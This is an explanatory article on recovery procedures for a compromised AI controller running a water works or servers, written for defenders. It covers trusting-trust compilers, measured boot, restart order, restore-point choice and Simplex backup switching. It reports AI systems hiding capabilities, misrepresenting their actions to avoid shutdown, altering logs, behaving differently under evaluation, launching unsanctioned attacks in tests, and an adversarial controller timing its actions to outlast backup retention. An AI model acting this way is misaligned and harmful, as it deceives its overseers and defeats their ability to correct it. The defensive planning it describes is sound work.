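# Recovery Procedures for a Compromised AI Controller

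## What it means to plan for a compromised AI controller

An AI controller is an AI system with authority to change the state of a physical process or a computer system without a person approving each action. In a town's water supply, for example, pumps lift treated water into a tower that feeds the taps. An AI system that reads the tank level, forecasts the morning demand and starts the pumps itself is an AI controller, but one that only suggests a schedule for an operator to carry out is not. Engineers call the computers, sensors and networks that run physical processes operational technology, or OT, to distinguish them from the office machines that handle email and billing. An AI that administers a company's servers is also a controller, even though it doesn't run a physical process.

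A controller is compromised when it no longer reliably acts for its operator. Planning for that case means deciding in advance how to restore safe water flow when the system that normally maintains it may be working against the people trying to fix it.

Many of the newer systems are agents built around a large language model. In joint guidance published in 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom describe such an agent as the model together with its tools, outside data sources, memory and planning workflows. The execution envelope is slightly wider and includes everything that shapes the agent's behaviour: the weights (the numbers produced by training that determine the model's outputs), prompts, memory, tools, plugins, runtime software and settings. Any of these can be compromised, so a clean model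 file alone is weak evidence that the agent is uncompromised.

### Three sources of compromise

Hijacking means that an outsider gains the use of a controller whose model and software are still the ones the operator installed. An attacker can do this with stolen credentials or through prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material the AI reads, such as an email or a web page. The agencies describe a case in which a company gives an agent broad access to its finance systems, contracts and email, and an attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses. The attacker gains the agent's privileges and uses them to alter contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look normal because the attacker carried out every step under a trusted identity.

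Tampering changes the controller itself. An attacker or a dishonest supplier corrupts the training data, edits the weights, or publishes a malicious tool under a name similar to a legitimate tool's. The hardest form to find is a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a model has been trained to show only when a certain trigger is present, such as a date or an odd phrase in a maintenance log.

A misaligned model pursues aims its developer or operator did not intend, and this can happen without an attacker. The agencies give a mild example, in which an agent instructed to maximise a system's uptime disables security updates because they require reboots. They also warn of a more serious problem, models that misrepresent their own actions to avoid shutdown.

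The repair depends on the source of the compromise. An operator can lock out a hijacker by closing the route in, replacing the keys and clearing any planted instructions from the agent's memory, and can then put the same model back to work. After tampering, the operator has to replace the altered part from a known-good state, meaning a stored copy or configuration that the operator has reason to believe predates the compromise. Most of the difficulty is in dating the compromise, since a backup made after the tampering will contain it too. Restoring from backup doesn't fix misalignment, because the model's aims are in its weights and the backup is a copy of those weights.

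There are exceptions. If the problem came from a badly worded goal, as in the uptime case, rewriting the goal may fix it. If it came with a model update, the previous version may not have it. The agencies recommend rollback to "known-good agent behaviours" when an agent becomes unpredictable, which is sound advice in both cases. But a record of good behaviour is weaker evidence than it looks, since a model may behave well for a year only because it encounters nothing that would make it misbehave.

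Operators will rarely know the source of the trouble when it starts. In the control room, a hijacked controller and a misaligned one both show up as pumps running at the wrong time. The plan's first steps therefore have to be safe whatever the source is, which rules out simply restoring last night's backup and resuming operation.

### Assume breach

Security specialists use the term "assume breach" for planning as if an adversary is already inside a system, so that defence includes limiting damage and recovering. Practitioners were using the phrase by 2008. The idea reached the press in December 2010, when Debora Plunkett, head of the US National Security Agency (NSA) arm that protected national security information, told a conference that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in". Fox News reported her remarks during the uproar over WikiLeaks' release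 of American diplomatic cables.

Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, argued that assuming breaches will happen was nothing new, since good security had always allowed for them. Rash blamed the cable leak on a failure to divide the data, which gave an army private at a base in Iraq access to messages about Russia. Rash recommended separating data into compartments so that an intruder who gets into the network can reach only one limited set.

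The "assume breach" rule came to include recovery gradually. Microsoft's *Red Teaming* (2014) made public a strategy the company had followed for years, in which its own staff attack its cloud services while colleagues practise detecting and responding. In iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, a Microsoft manager explained that the company changed its approach because most of the money had gone to preventing a breach and too little thought to what to do after one. Shinder (2016), in *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, listed forensics and recovery among the things the company rehearsed. NSA's *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) includes assume breach among its guiding principles and asks defenders to be ready for "rapid damage assessment, control, and recovery operations". The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since applied the rule to industrial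 plant, telling infrastructure operators to assume that in a conflict intruders "will have some access to the OT network", as Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The rule applies only imperfectly to AI controllers. Compartments help so much in an office network because an intruder starts with little access and has to work for more. An AI controller starts with authority over the pumps, because running them is its job. Compartments can keep it away from the billing system and the backups, but they cannot stop it from draining the tower.

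The evidence on AI capability now strongly supports planning as though the controller itself were the intruder. In the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), government testers reported that the two OpenAI models broke into a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run, without human help and with no planted route for them to find. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that conditions favoured the models, because safeguards were disabled, no security team was on watch and a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, that model's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, less than one shift at a water works. An earlier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had already compromised a simulated industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step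 AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. Such skill helps outsiders who want to hijack a controller, and a network barrier strong enough to contain a malfunctioning program may not contain a capable model.

There is less evidence that a model would use such skill to cause harm without being asked. *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described tests in which the model created false identities and pushed malicious code into simulated open-source projects. The AI Security Institute found these unsanctioned attacks more frequent than with earlier OpenAI models. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that over the summer of 2026 models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. Martin also noted that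 nobody had yet observed a rise in cyberattacks to match the year's record rate of software patches.

None of these models was running a plant, and test results do not translate into a yearly probability of a hostile controller at a particular water works. Operators can still plan without that figure, up to a point. Suppose an operator puts the chance of a hostile controller at one in a thousand per year and the cost of an outage with no means of recovery at $200 million. Preparation that would avert the whole loss is then worth up to $200,000 a year. AI control researchers similarly plan as though a model might be adversarial, whether or not it is. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners take a similar position, advising organisations to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They also advise limiting agents to low-risk tasks, though they note that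 agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

### The stages of a response

Security teams usually divide their work on an incident into five stages: preparation, detection, containment, eradication and recovery. Preparation is everything done beforehand, such as storing known-good copies and deciding who may disconnect the AI outside working hours. Detection is noticing that something is wrong. Containment means stopping the compromised system from doing further harm or spreading. At the water works, that would mean cutting both its network links and its control of the pumps. Eradication means removing the compromise from every place where it could persist. Recovery brings the process back to normal. Where an AI controller is involved, recovery also includes the return to service, which covers whether the controller regains authority after the incident and, if it does,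 in what stages.

The agencies list fewer stages in their guidance on agents. They ask operators to write and test procedures to "detect, contain and recover from agent compromise", but they don't separately mention eradication, the stage where a misaligned model causes the most trouble.

The scheme was developed around office computers, and a team can unplug an infected file server and take a week to restore it. A town can't go that long without water, so someone or something else has to run the pumps as soon as the AI is contained. The main candidates are people and a backup controller, which is a simple, separately built controller that can keep the process safe without the AI. For a water tower, the backup might be little more than a float switch that starts a pump when the level drops.

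Manual reversion means that people take over from the automation using simple, direct controls, such as a hand switch on the pump or a wheel on the valve. It works only if those controls still exist, their wiring bypasses the AI, and somebody on shift knows how to use them.

If the plant has stopped altogether, the operator faces a black start. In the electricity industry, this term means restarting a power grid from generators that need no outside electricity, and engineers have rehearsed this under simulated cyberattack. By extension, it means restarting any system without the services it normally relies on. For an AI-run plant, those could include the AI, the network, the login server and the cloud store that holds the backups.

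### What an adversarial controller can do that a broken one does not

Much of what engineers know about recovering from breakdowns assumes that the fault will not try to influence the repair, though few plans state this. An adversarial controller, unlike a worn bearing, can respond to the repair crew, and four kinds of behaviour distinguish it from an ordinary fault.

A compromised AI controller can give operators false reports. A failed level sensor is usually easy to notice because it sticks at one value or disagrees with nearby sensors. But a controller that writes the readings to the operator's screen can keep them all in agreement while the water tower empties. The agencies warn that some AI systems have given false information or hidden their capabilities, and that compromised agents can alter logs. They advise using several independent monitoring systems and checking the agent's reports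 against them. In a waterworks, an independent monitor may be a glass gauge on the side of the tank that someone walks out to read.

A compromised controller can damage the means of recovery. A breakdown destroys backups only by accident, but an adversarial controller with the right permissions can delete them deliberately, lock the engineers' accounts or change the settings on the standby pump. It often has those permissions for legitimate reasons. In another of the agencies' scenarios, an agent that installs software patches has broad write access to the file system, and a malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both, which removes the record investigators would have used.

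A compromised controller can leave behind copies or changes that replacing the model does not remove. It might create a new account, schedule a task for next month, write instructions into its own memory or start sub-agents, and the agencies describe compromised agents passing malicious plans to other agents. The change could also be in outside software, as in GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks on open-source projects. An operator who wiped the machine and reinstalled everything could then bring the malicious code back in with the next software update.

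A compromised controller can also time its misbehaviour, which undermines the usual way of deciding that a repaired machine is fit to run. If faults arrive at random at a steady rate λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). After 300 hours without a fault, an engineer can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/300, or one fault per hundred hours, because any higher rate would produce a fault-free run that long less than 5% of the time. This calculation assumes that faults occur regardless of whether anyone is watching, but a backdoor activates only when its trigger appears, and the agencies note that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. For such a controller, 300 fault-free hours on the test bench are almost no evidence of how it will behave on the first holiday weekend with one person on shift.

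The four also make each other worse. False reports delay detection, and during that delay the plant's routine backups overwrite clean copies with ones made after the compromise. By the time anyone looks for a known-good state, there may be none left, even if the controller never deleted a file.

Recovery therefore relies on things the controller could never reach, such as an offline copy, a paper drawing of the pipework, the float switch, and an operator who remembers which valve sticks. The trusted base is the smallest set of people, hardware, software and records that must be sound for recovery to work. Operators have reason to keep it small because they must verify every item in it without going through the AI.

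## Theory of what must be trusted before a restart

Each item added to the trusted base makes it more likely that something in the base is unsound. If each item independently has a 1% chance of carrying a hidden change, a base of 10 items has about a 90% chance (0.99^10) of being wholly sound, and a base of 100 items has about a 37% chance. Checking the items improves those odds but takes skilled people's time, which is scarce during an outage.

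It helps to write down which components must be trusted. Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, did so before testing how well a Linux computer could protect the memory, instructions and settings of an agent running on it. They trusted the core of the operating system, the monitoring, backup and access-control software, and the underlying storage, none of which the agent could alter. They also listed the threats they left out, including tampering with the model's weights and an attacker who controls both the agent and the defences. A water works could draw up a similar list before an incident and strike out everything its AI controller has ever had permission to change. What remains may not be enough to restart the plant.

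### Thompson's compiler

Reinstalling everything from clean source code may not solve the problem. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, gives the classic argument for why. It concerns the compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into a binary, the machine instructions that a computer runs. Thompson built the argument in three stages.

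Thompson began with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source code. He pointed out that such a program can carry any amount of extra material and will copy that too.

The next stage shows that a compiler can contain information that its source code doesn't. The compiler for the C language is itself written in C. Suppose programmers want it to recognise "\v" as the code for a vertical tab, which is character number 11. They first write 11 into the compiler's source, compile it and install the result. The installed compiler now recognises "\v", so they can replace the 11 in the source with "\v" and compile again. The number is no longer in the source, but every later compiler gets it from the binary that compiled it.

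Thompson then used the same trick to hide an attack. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he chose. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted that, so he added a second piece of code, which recognised the compiler itself and inserted both pieces into any new copy. After compiling this version once, he could delete both pieces from the source, and the compiler would still add them whenever it compiled the clean source. He concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

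Thompson tried the attack on another group at Bell Labs. Wheeler reports in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that a bug made the tampered compiler grow by one byte each time it compiled itself. The group noticed the growth and experimented until the self-copying broke, perhaps without realising what they had found. Less elaborate attacks on programmers' tools have done damage. In 2015, developers using a counterfeit copy of Apple's programming software unknowingly put malicious code into more than 4,000 iPhone and iPad apps, by one security company's estimate.

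For an operator, this means the build tools belong in the trusted base along with the source code. If an AI controller had write access to the machine that compiles the pump software, the recovery team could read every line of the source code, find nothing wrong, and still reinstall compromised software.

### Checking one compiler with another

A practical test for Thompson's attack appeared two decades later. Wheeler (2010), in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a paper first presented in 2005, developed an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A, its published source code S, and a second, unrelated compiler T. The test has three steps:

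1. Compile S with A. The result should be identical to A. This is a control, to establish that the compiler can reproduce itself at all.
2. Compile S with T, and call the result B. Its machine instructions will usually differ from A's, because T translates differently. But if A really came from S, then A and B are two translations of the same program and should behave alike.
3. Compile S with B. Two compilers that behave alike must produce the same output from the same input, so this result should match A bit for bit.

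If it matches, A contains nothing that S does not account for. A never runs in the second and third steps, so hidden code inside it cannot interfere. T can be slow, or even malicious in some unrelated way, as long as it contains no hidden code that affects this test. The defender also picks T after the attack, so an attacker would have had to tamper in advance with whichever compiler the defender might choose.

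Wheeler's later dissertation added a formal proof and applied the method to four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that he had corrupted on purpose. The proof assumes that the compiler always gives the same output for the same input and that T is sound in the relevant respect. Jeremiah Orians, who works on building software from minimal starting code, objected that the method solves nothing unless the defender already has either a trusted compiler or two compilers that share no compromise. Wheeler (2023), in *Blog post about a talk by Ken Thompson*, answered that his dissertation explains how to obtain them, and that his approach and Orians's support each other. Diverse double-compiling makes an attacker's job much harder, but the strength of the result depends on how different the two compilers are. When developers used the method on GNU Mes, they got identical results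 on three versions of Linux, but all three runs used some version of GCC.

Even after a match, somebody still has to read the source code, because a malicious instruction written openly in S will pass the test.

Few water utilities will ever compile their own control software, and many have no right to see its source. Wheeler suggested that government agencies or other trusted bodies could run the test and publish fingerprints of the binaries that pass. The operator's job is then to get diversity with little effort by rebuilding with tools the AI never touched, from original read-only discs, on a machine with no network connection. An old version downloaded from the internet during the incident is weaker evidence, since an attacker could have altered it.

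The other approach is to shrink the starting point until a person can check it. *Reduced Binary Seed Bootstrap* (2018) described how Guix, a version of Linux, had depended on about 250 megabytes of ready-made binaries that were "next to impossible" to inspect. By the time of Guix's *The Full-Source Bootstrap* (2023), its developers could trace more than 22,000 software packages back to one 357-byte program. That program's source is a list of hexadecimal digits, two per byte, so a patient reader could check all 714 digits from a printout. The developers still had to trust a 25-megabyte program that drove the process, and the Linux kernel underneath.

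Thompson's problem now extends to AI systems that write software, including their own. Roesner and Kohno (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited*, found that when coding agents built their own successors, contamination from bad test material often persisted through further rounds on clean material. An operator should therefore keep the suspect agent, and other agents built on the same model, away from the rebuilding work. Wheeler's method offers little help with the model's weights, because training rarely gives exactly the same weights twice. Even a perfect match would only show that the weights came from their training data, which is far too large for anyone to read through for hidden behaviour.

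### Root of trust and measured boot

Thompson warned that tampering gets harder to detect at lower levels of the machine. Firmware is the software below the operating system that runs as soon as the power comes on. It is stored on the computer's own chips, so wiping the disk leaves it untouched. Guidelines from the US standards agency (NIST, 2018) ask manufacturers to protect firmware from unauthorised changes, detect any that occur, and provide a secure way to recover.

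Each layer of software can check the one above it, but the first component has nothing beneath it that can check it. This component is called the root of trust, and the rest of the machine relies on it. A hardware root of trust is usually a small block of boot code that is difficult or impossible to alter, together with a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM).

Measured boot uses these parts to keep a record of what the machine loaded. The first block of code computes a hash of the next piece of software before running it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and in practice any change to the file changes the fingerprint. The second piece then measures the third before handing over control, and so on up to the operating system. At every step the TPM combines the new measurement m with the value R already in its register:

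R_new = H(R_old, m), where H is the hash function.

Software can add to the register in this way but cannot write to it directly, and the network equipment maker Juniper notes that the register clears only when the hardware resets. A malicious program that loads third can falsify the measurement of the fourth program, but it cannot erase its own measurement because the second program recorded it before the malicious one ran. The TPM then signs the register's contents with a key that only it can use, and a separate machine compares them with the expected values.

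Trusted Firmware-A's *Measured Boot Design* makes clear that measured boot only records the code that was present. It doesn't establish whether that code should run. If the measurements match expected values that were recorded after the compromise, the compromise is still in place. The machine that compares them must also be one that the AI controller couldn't alter, so it is part of the trusted base. None of this helps if the chip itself is unsound, and Wheeler observes that comparing two chips is fundamentally harder than comparing two files.

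### Restart order and circular dependencies

A plant may have sound copies of everything and still fail to restart because its services depend on each other to start. In the typical case, staff need the login service to open the backup store, but the backup store holds the only copy of the login service. Nobody notices this in normal operation because both are already running.

An operator can find such loops by drawing a dependency graph, with a dot for every service and an arrow from each service to whatever it needs. The arrows should show what a service needs to start from nothing, which is often more than it needs to keep running. A simplified graph for a water works might contain these entries:

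| Service | What it needs to start after a wipe |
|---|---|
| Clock | Nothing |
| Backup store | Clock, login service |
| Login service | Clock, backup store |
| Control-room screens | Login service |
| AI controller | Login service, backup store, control-room screens |

An operator can find the restart order by crossing off any service that depends on no others, deleting it from the other services' lists of dependencies, and repeating. Here the clock goes first, and then the procedure stops because every remaining service depends on another. Whenever that happens, the remaining services must contain a loop. In this case, the backup store and the login service depend on each other.

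The operator can break the loop by giving the backup store its own emergency account, with the password on paper in a safe. The store then needs only the clock, and the restart order becomes clock, backup store, login service, screens and AI controller. The trusted base then also includes the sheet of paper and anyone who can open the safe.

The procedure is easy to automate for hundreds of services, but it can't find a dependency that is missing from the graph. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* (2026), written for the water industry, lists several services that plant systems share with the office network and that utilities are likely to miss: the login directory, the service that looks up network names, clock synchronisation, the software that runs virtual machines, and backups. In 2017, the shipping company Maersk had to rebuild from a single surviving copy of its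 login directory. Updates can also create new loops. The Guix developers found that GCC, which compiles C++, had itself required a C++ compiler since 2013. A graph is therefore reliable only if someone redraws it after major changes and occasionally tests it by starting the equipment from cold.

If the plant has an AI controller, the dependency graph needs a second set of arrows showing what the controller can change. Any service that the restart depends on and the controller can alter needs to be replaced or separated from the controller. The restart may also depend on the AI itself, for example if engineers rely on it to find the wiring diagrams.

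### What a hash proves about a model

After an incident, an operator may hash the model file and find that the result matches the hash the developer published. This proves that the file is the one the developer released. It is no evidence that the model behaves well, because a backdoor trained in before release, or an aim the developer never intended, would already be in the published file. Tests of the model's behaviour can add some evidence, but they also have limits.

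The hash also covers only one part of the agent. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, examines compromises that lie dormant in an agent until something activates them, and argues that investigators should examine the full execution envelope. Up to early August 2026, Matsuoka found no public record of a dormant compromise leading to destruction across many agents, or of forensic proof that a released model contained a trained-in backdoor. Each element of the sequence has appeared in experiments or real incidents, so the paper makes a good case for preparing, but it does not estimate how likely the whole sequence is.

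Its recovery procedure begins by removing the agents' power to act, which the operator can do without knowing where the compromise is. The operator cancels their credentials, blocks outgoing connections, stops the agents from forwarding messages or synchronising with one another, and makes shared storage read-only.

Investigators next preserve the evidence. They keep the logs that were stored outside the agent's reach and record hashes of every part of the envelope: the model and any adapters (small add-on sets of weights), the runtime software, start-up prompts, skills, plugins, tool descriptions, memory databases, search indexes, summaries and policy settings. Wiping the machine first would destroy material that could show when the compromise happened.

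The operator then rebuilds each changeable part from an independently protected source. Matsuoka advises against restoring an agent's memory as a single opaque database, since the harmful entry may be inside it. Reconstructing the memory from records of known origin is safer. The operator reinstalls skills from a fixed list of approved versions and prevents other agents from copying contaminated material back. The operator restores network access and authority gradually, after issuing new credentials and running tests.

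*Safe to Resume?* (2026) shows that recovery can go wrong even from a sound checkpoint if the agent's memory, its files and the outside world no longer agree. If a team restores Monday's files but leaves Thursday's memory, the agent may consider a check complete even though it ran that check on files that are no longer there. Restoring a checkpoint also doesn't reverse physical changes in the plant, so a tank that was full at the checkpoint may now be nearly empty.

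Matsuoka recommends keeping the means of recovery permanently out of the agents' reach. Ordinary agents should have no access to the accounts that control backups and no power to shorten how long the operator keeps them, and at least one copy should be offline or under separate administration. Chen and colleagues tested the central part of this advice by storing backups under either the agent's own account or a protected one, then running two kinds of attack. When the attack only corrupted the agent's files, both kinds of backup restored them. When it also tried to destroy the backups, only the protected ones survived. In further trials, protected backups restored the files exactly after all eight attacks tried. The experiment was small and used one Linux set-up, but the result follows directly from which accounts had permission to delete the backups, so it should hold elsewhere.

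There is much less evidence on how well whole agents recover. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey covering 435 works, finds that none of the 27 it singles out reports how often recovery succeeds, how much is lost or what resources it takes. Another survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), sensibly proposes that anyone announcing a successful recovery should at least list everything derived from the bad state that they repaired and tested, and everything they could not reach.

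### Choosing a restore point

Even with protected backups, an operator must choose which one to restore. A recent copy may contain the compromise, while restoring an older one discards more legitimate work. Chen and colleagues started from a restore point they already knew to be good, but an operator during an incident has to guess which one is good.

Suppose, for illustration, that the time between compromise and discovery follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 20 days. A backup is clean if it is older than the compromise, so a backup that is t days old is clean with probability 1 − e^(−t/20). That probability is 78% for a 30-day-old backup and 95% for a 60-day-old one.

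Now let each day of age cost c in lost work, and let restoring a contaminated copy cost L. The expected cost of using a backup of age a is

ca + Le^(−a/20).

Going back one more day adds a loss of c and reduces the expected loss from a failed restore by (L/20)e^(−a/20). These are equal at the best age, a = 20 ln(L/20c). If a failed restore is as bad as losing 200 days of work, L/c is 200 and the best age is 20 ln 10, or about 46 days.

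| Age of backup | Chance it is clean | Expected cost, in days of lost work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 30% | 148 |
| 30 days | 78% | 75 |
| 46 days | 90% | 66 |
| 60 days | 95% | 70 |
| 90 days | 99% | 92 |

Going back two weeks too far adds little to the expected loss here, while the habit of restoring last week's copy more than doubles it. A poor estimate of the mean also adds little. If the true mean were 40 days, the 46-day-old copy would have an expected loss of 109 days, against 104 for the best choice.

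The exponential model fails when an adversary chooses when to act. If the operator deletes backups after 90 days, the model gives a chance of e^(−4.5), or about 1%, that the compromise is older than every remaining copy. But an AI controller that can read the backup schedule, or an attacker who knows it, can wait until day 91 after the compromise to do anything noticeable. Every copy is then contaminated, so the chance of a clean restore is zero at every age and the expected cost becomes ca + L. Minimizing this cost would select the newest backup, but only because all of them fail and the newest loses the least work. A better estimate of the mean delay would not help, since the adversary sets the delay after seeing the retention period.

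Longer retention still helps if waiting is risky for the adversary. With a 1% chance of discovery each day, a hidden compromise has a 40% chance of lasting 90 days unnoticed but less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. This benefit depends on having a monitor good enough to achieve the 1% rate. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a standard tool for spotting changed files flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but it also flagged 32 of 60 ordinary sessions. Staff who see that many false alarms may well stop investigating them, and the alarms will do little to show when the compromise began.

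A cheaper defence is to keep a few copies indefinitely. If their ages double from one day to 1,024 days, only eleven copies are needed. The operator can also lose less work by separating data that changes slowly from data that changes daily. Pump settings and control programs can come from a very old copy, while customer records and meter readings can come from a recent one after inspection.

The most valuable copy may be the plant's configuration from before the AI was installed, because it predates anything the controller could have done. If the AI model's weights were already compromised when the operator bought it, the operator has no comparable clean copy of the model.

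## Theory of handing control to a simple backup in time

A backup controller can run the process while a team rebuilds the AI, but only if it takes over in time. A tank that is filling too fast, for example, may overflow within the hour. For some machines, engineers can calculate the latest safe moment to hand over control and prove that a handover by then will work whatever the main controller does.

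### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, published the standard design for handing control to a simple backup, called Simplex, in 2001. Crenshaw (2008) describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. Simplex has a capable main controller that nobody has been able to verify and a backup simple enough for engineers to prove safe. A switch gives control to the backup when the main controller is about to make the system unsafe.

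In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha (2008) explained the principle with a sorting program. Suppose programmers have proved that a slow program sorts lists correctly but can't prove the same of a fast one. They allow the fast program to reorder the items but not to add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order, which is much quicker than sorting. If the fast program fails the check or runs out of time, the slow one sorts the list, so the output is correct even if the fast program is malicious.

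A pump command is harder to check because there is no single right answer. Sha's solution was to check only whether the system would still be within its stability margin after the command. The switch rejects any command that might lead to instability. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose elaborate flight software is meant to stay within the limits of a second controller based on the older and simpler control laws of the 747.

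This suits a compromised AI controller well, because the switch works without identifying why a command is dangerous. It responds the same way to a hijacked, tampered or misaligned controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the backup doesn't need to do everything the AI does. A float switch, for example, can stand in for a system that forecasts the morning's demand. A second copy of the AI would be a poor backup because duplicates can share design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns, and two copies of a backdoored model would share the backdoor.

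### The recoverable region

The switch has to act before the process becomes unsafe, since the backup needs time to work. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can keep the process safe indefinitely. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, define it as follows. Let s be the state of the process, a the main controller's proposed command, and f(s, a) the state one time step later. Let β(s) be the command the backup would give, and U the set of unsafe states. The recoverable region R is the largest set for which

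- R contains no state in U, and
- if s is in R, then f(s, β(s)) is also in R.

The second condition means that a process under the backup's control never leaves the region. The switching rule follows directly:

Switch to the backup if f(s, a) ∉ R.

The backup takes over as soon as the main controller proposes a command that would put the process in a state from which the backup is not guaranteed to recover it.

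Phan and colleagues use a small wheeled rover as an example. Its backup simply brakes, and the stopping distance from speed v is v²/2a_max, where a_max is the strongest braking available. At its top speed of 0.8 m/s, with braking of 1.6 m/s², the rover needs 0.2 m to stop. They add 0.2 m of clearance and 0.01 m for gaps between the sensors, so at that speed the rover must be at least 0.41 m from any obstacle. At 0.3 m and top speed, it hasn't hit anything but is already outside the recoverable region.

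A water tank works the same way, only more slowly. Suppose a tank overflows at 4.0 m and the worst possible command raises the level by 0.02 m a minute. Switching to the backup takes 10 minutes, and the backup needs another 5 to stop the rise. If the switch acts at level h, the level can reach

h + 0.02 × (10 + 5) = h + 0.3 m.

The switch must therefore act by the time the water reaches 3.7 m. This calculation assumes the water keeps rising at the full rate until the backup stops it, which is slightly cautious. A real plant would add a margin, because a peak of exactly 4.0 m leaves no room for error.

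Most of that 0.3 m comes from the slow switch. A float that cuts the AI's control within seconds could wait until 3.9 m, which would leave the AI more of the tank to work with. Engineers have an incentive to delay the switch, because switching too early wastes the better controller. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) describes a design that, in simulated tests on a small power network, switched only shortly before a violation became unavoidable. In the same experiments, it also kept the network safe when an attacker tampered with the neural controller's inputs.

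Using several backups also lets the switch allow more of the main controller's commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested this on a delivery robot that had to stay within a metre of its path. They worked out in advance where each backup could recover the robot on bends of different sharpness. While the robot moved, the switch allowed a command if at least one backup could still recover the robot afterwards on the bends ahead. The check took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst. Looking one step ahead was enough in a simulation that used the same equations as the paper's proof, but the switch had to look further ahead under more realistic physics.

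*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces the requirement to prove the backup safe in advance with checks made while the system runs. This allows more capable backups, including neural networks. It seems a poor trade for a water works, because the float switch is already easy to verify.

### Restarting the controller before it can do harm

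Simplex depends on the switch, which many versions run on the same computer as the main controller. Abdi, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Preserving Physical Safety Under Cyber Attacks*, object that an attacker who controls the whole computer also controls the switch. One remedy is separate hardware. *Systemization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of resilient control systems, describes a design called BlueBox in which an isolated safety controller vetoes any command that would flip a drone or take it out of its permitted area.

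Abdi and colleagues proposed a cheaper remedy that needs one computer and a protected timer. It relies on physical inertia, because even an attacker with full control needs time to overheat a warehouse or overfill a tank. The design repeats this cycle:

1. The timer, which is a separate chip, restarts the computer. The computer loads its software from read-only memory.
2. The backup runs the process while all outside connections stay closed. Meanwhile, another program calculates how long the process could survive the worst possible commands.
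3. That program sets the timer for the next restart. The timer accepts one setting per cycle and ignores any others until it goes off.
4. The computer opens its connections, and the main controller takes over until the timer goes off.

The calculation in step 2 searches for a safety window λ. Whatever commands the main controller gives, the process must stay safe throughout λ, and at the end of λ it must be in a state from which the backup can recover it. If a restart takes T_s, the next one must begin no later than λ − T_s from now. The program tests candidate values of λ against the full range of commands the motors, valves or heaters can carry out, so it doesn't need to predict what an attacker will do.

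Suppose the computer in the tank example restarts with the water at 3.0 m, and a restart takes 10 minutes, as the switch did. The backup needs 5 minutes to stop the rise, so it must take over by 3.9 m. The worst command would bring the water to that level in 0.9/0.02 = 45 minutes, which is the safety window. Because a restart takes 10 minutes, the next one must begin within 35 minutes, by which time the level could be as high as 3.7 m.

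| Level when the main controller takes over | Longest safe time until the next restart |
|---|---|
| 2.5 m | 60 minutes |
| 3.0 m | 35 minutes |
| 3.3 m | 20 minutes |
| 3.5 m | 10 minutes |
| 3.7 m | None |

The program has to repeat the calculation in every cycle. If an engineer fixed the timer at 35 minutes, a hostile controller could wait for a cycle that began at 3.5 m and overflow the tank before the timer ran out. When the water is too high for any interval to be safe, the backup keeps control until it has lowered the level.

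Abdi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated warehouse and a real laboratory helicopter fixed to a stand. The longest safety window was 6,235 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) for the warehouse and 1.23 seconds for the helicopter, whose computer took 0.39 seconds to restart. In the warehouse attack, a malicious controller ran the heaters at full power on a hot day, but the restart came before the room passed its limit of 30°C. On the helicopter, they disabled the main controller, gave it false sensor readings and turned off the motors. The helicopter never hit the surface below, although it made no progress along its route in the most extreme attack.

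That loss of useful work is the design's main drawback. The warehouse's main controller was available 99.9% of the time, while the helicopter's was available 51.2% of the time on average. Moving the backup to a protected part of the processor, where it can take over without a restart, raised the helicopter's figure to 85.1%. In the tank example, the AI would work for at most 35 minutes in every 45, or 78% of the time, so a faster restart would be worth paying for.

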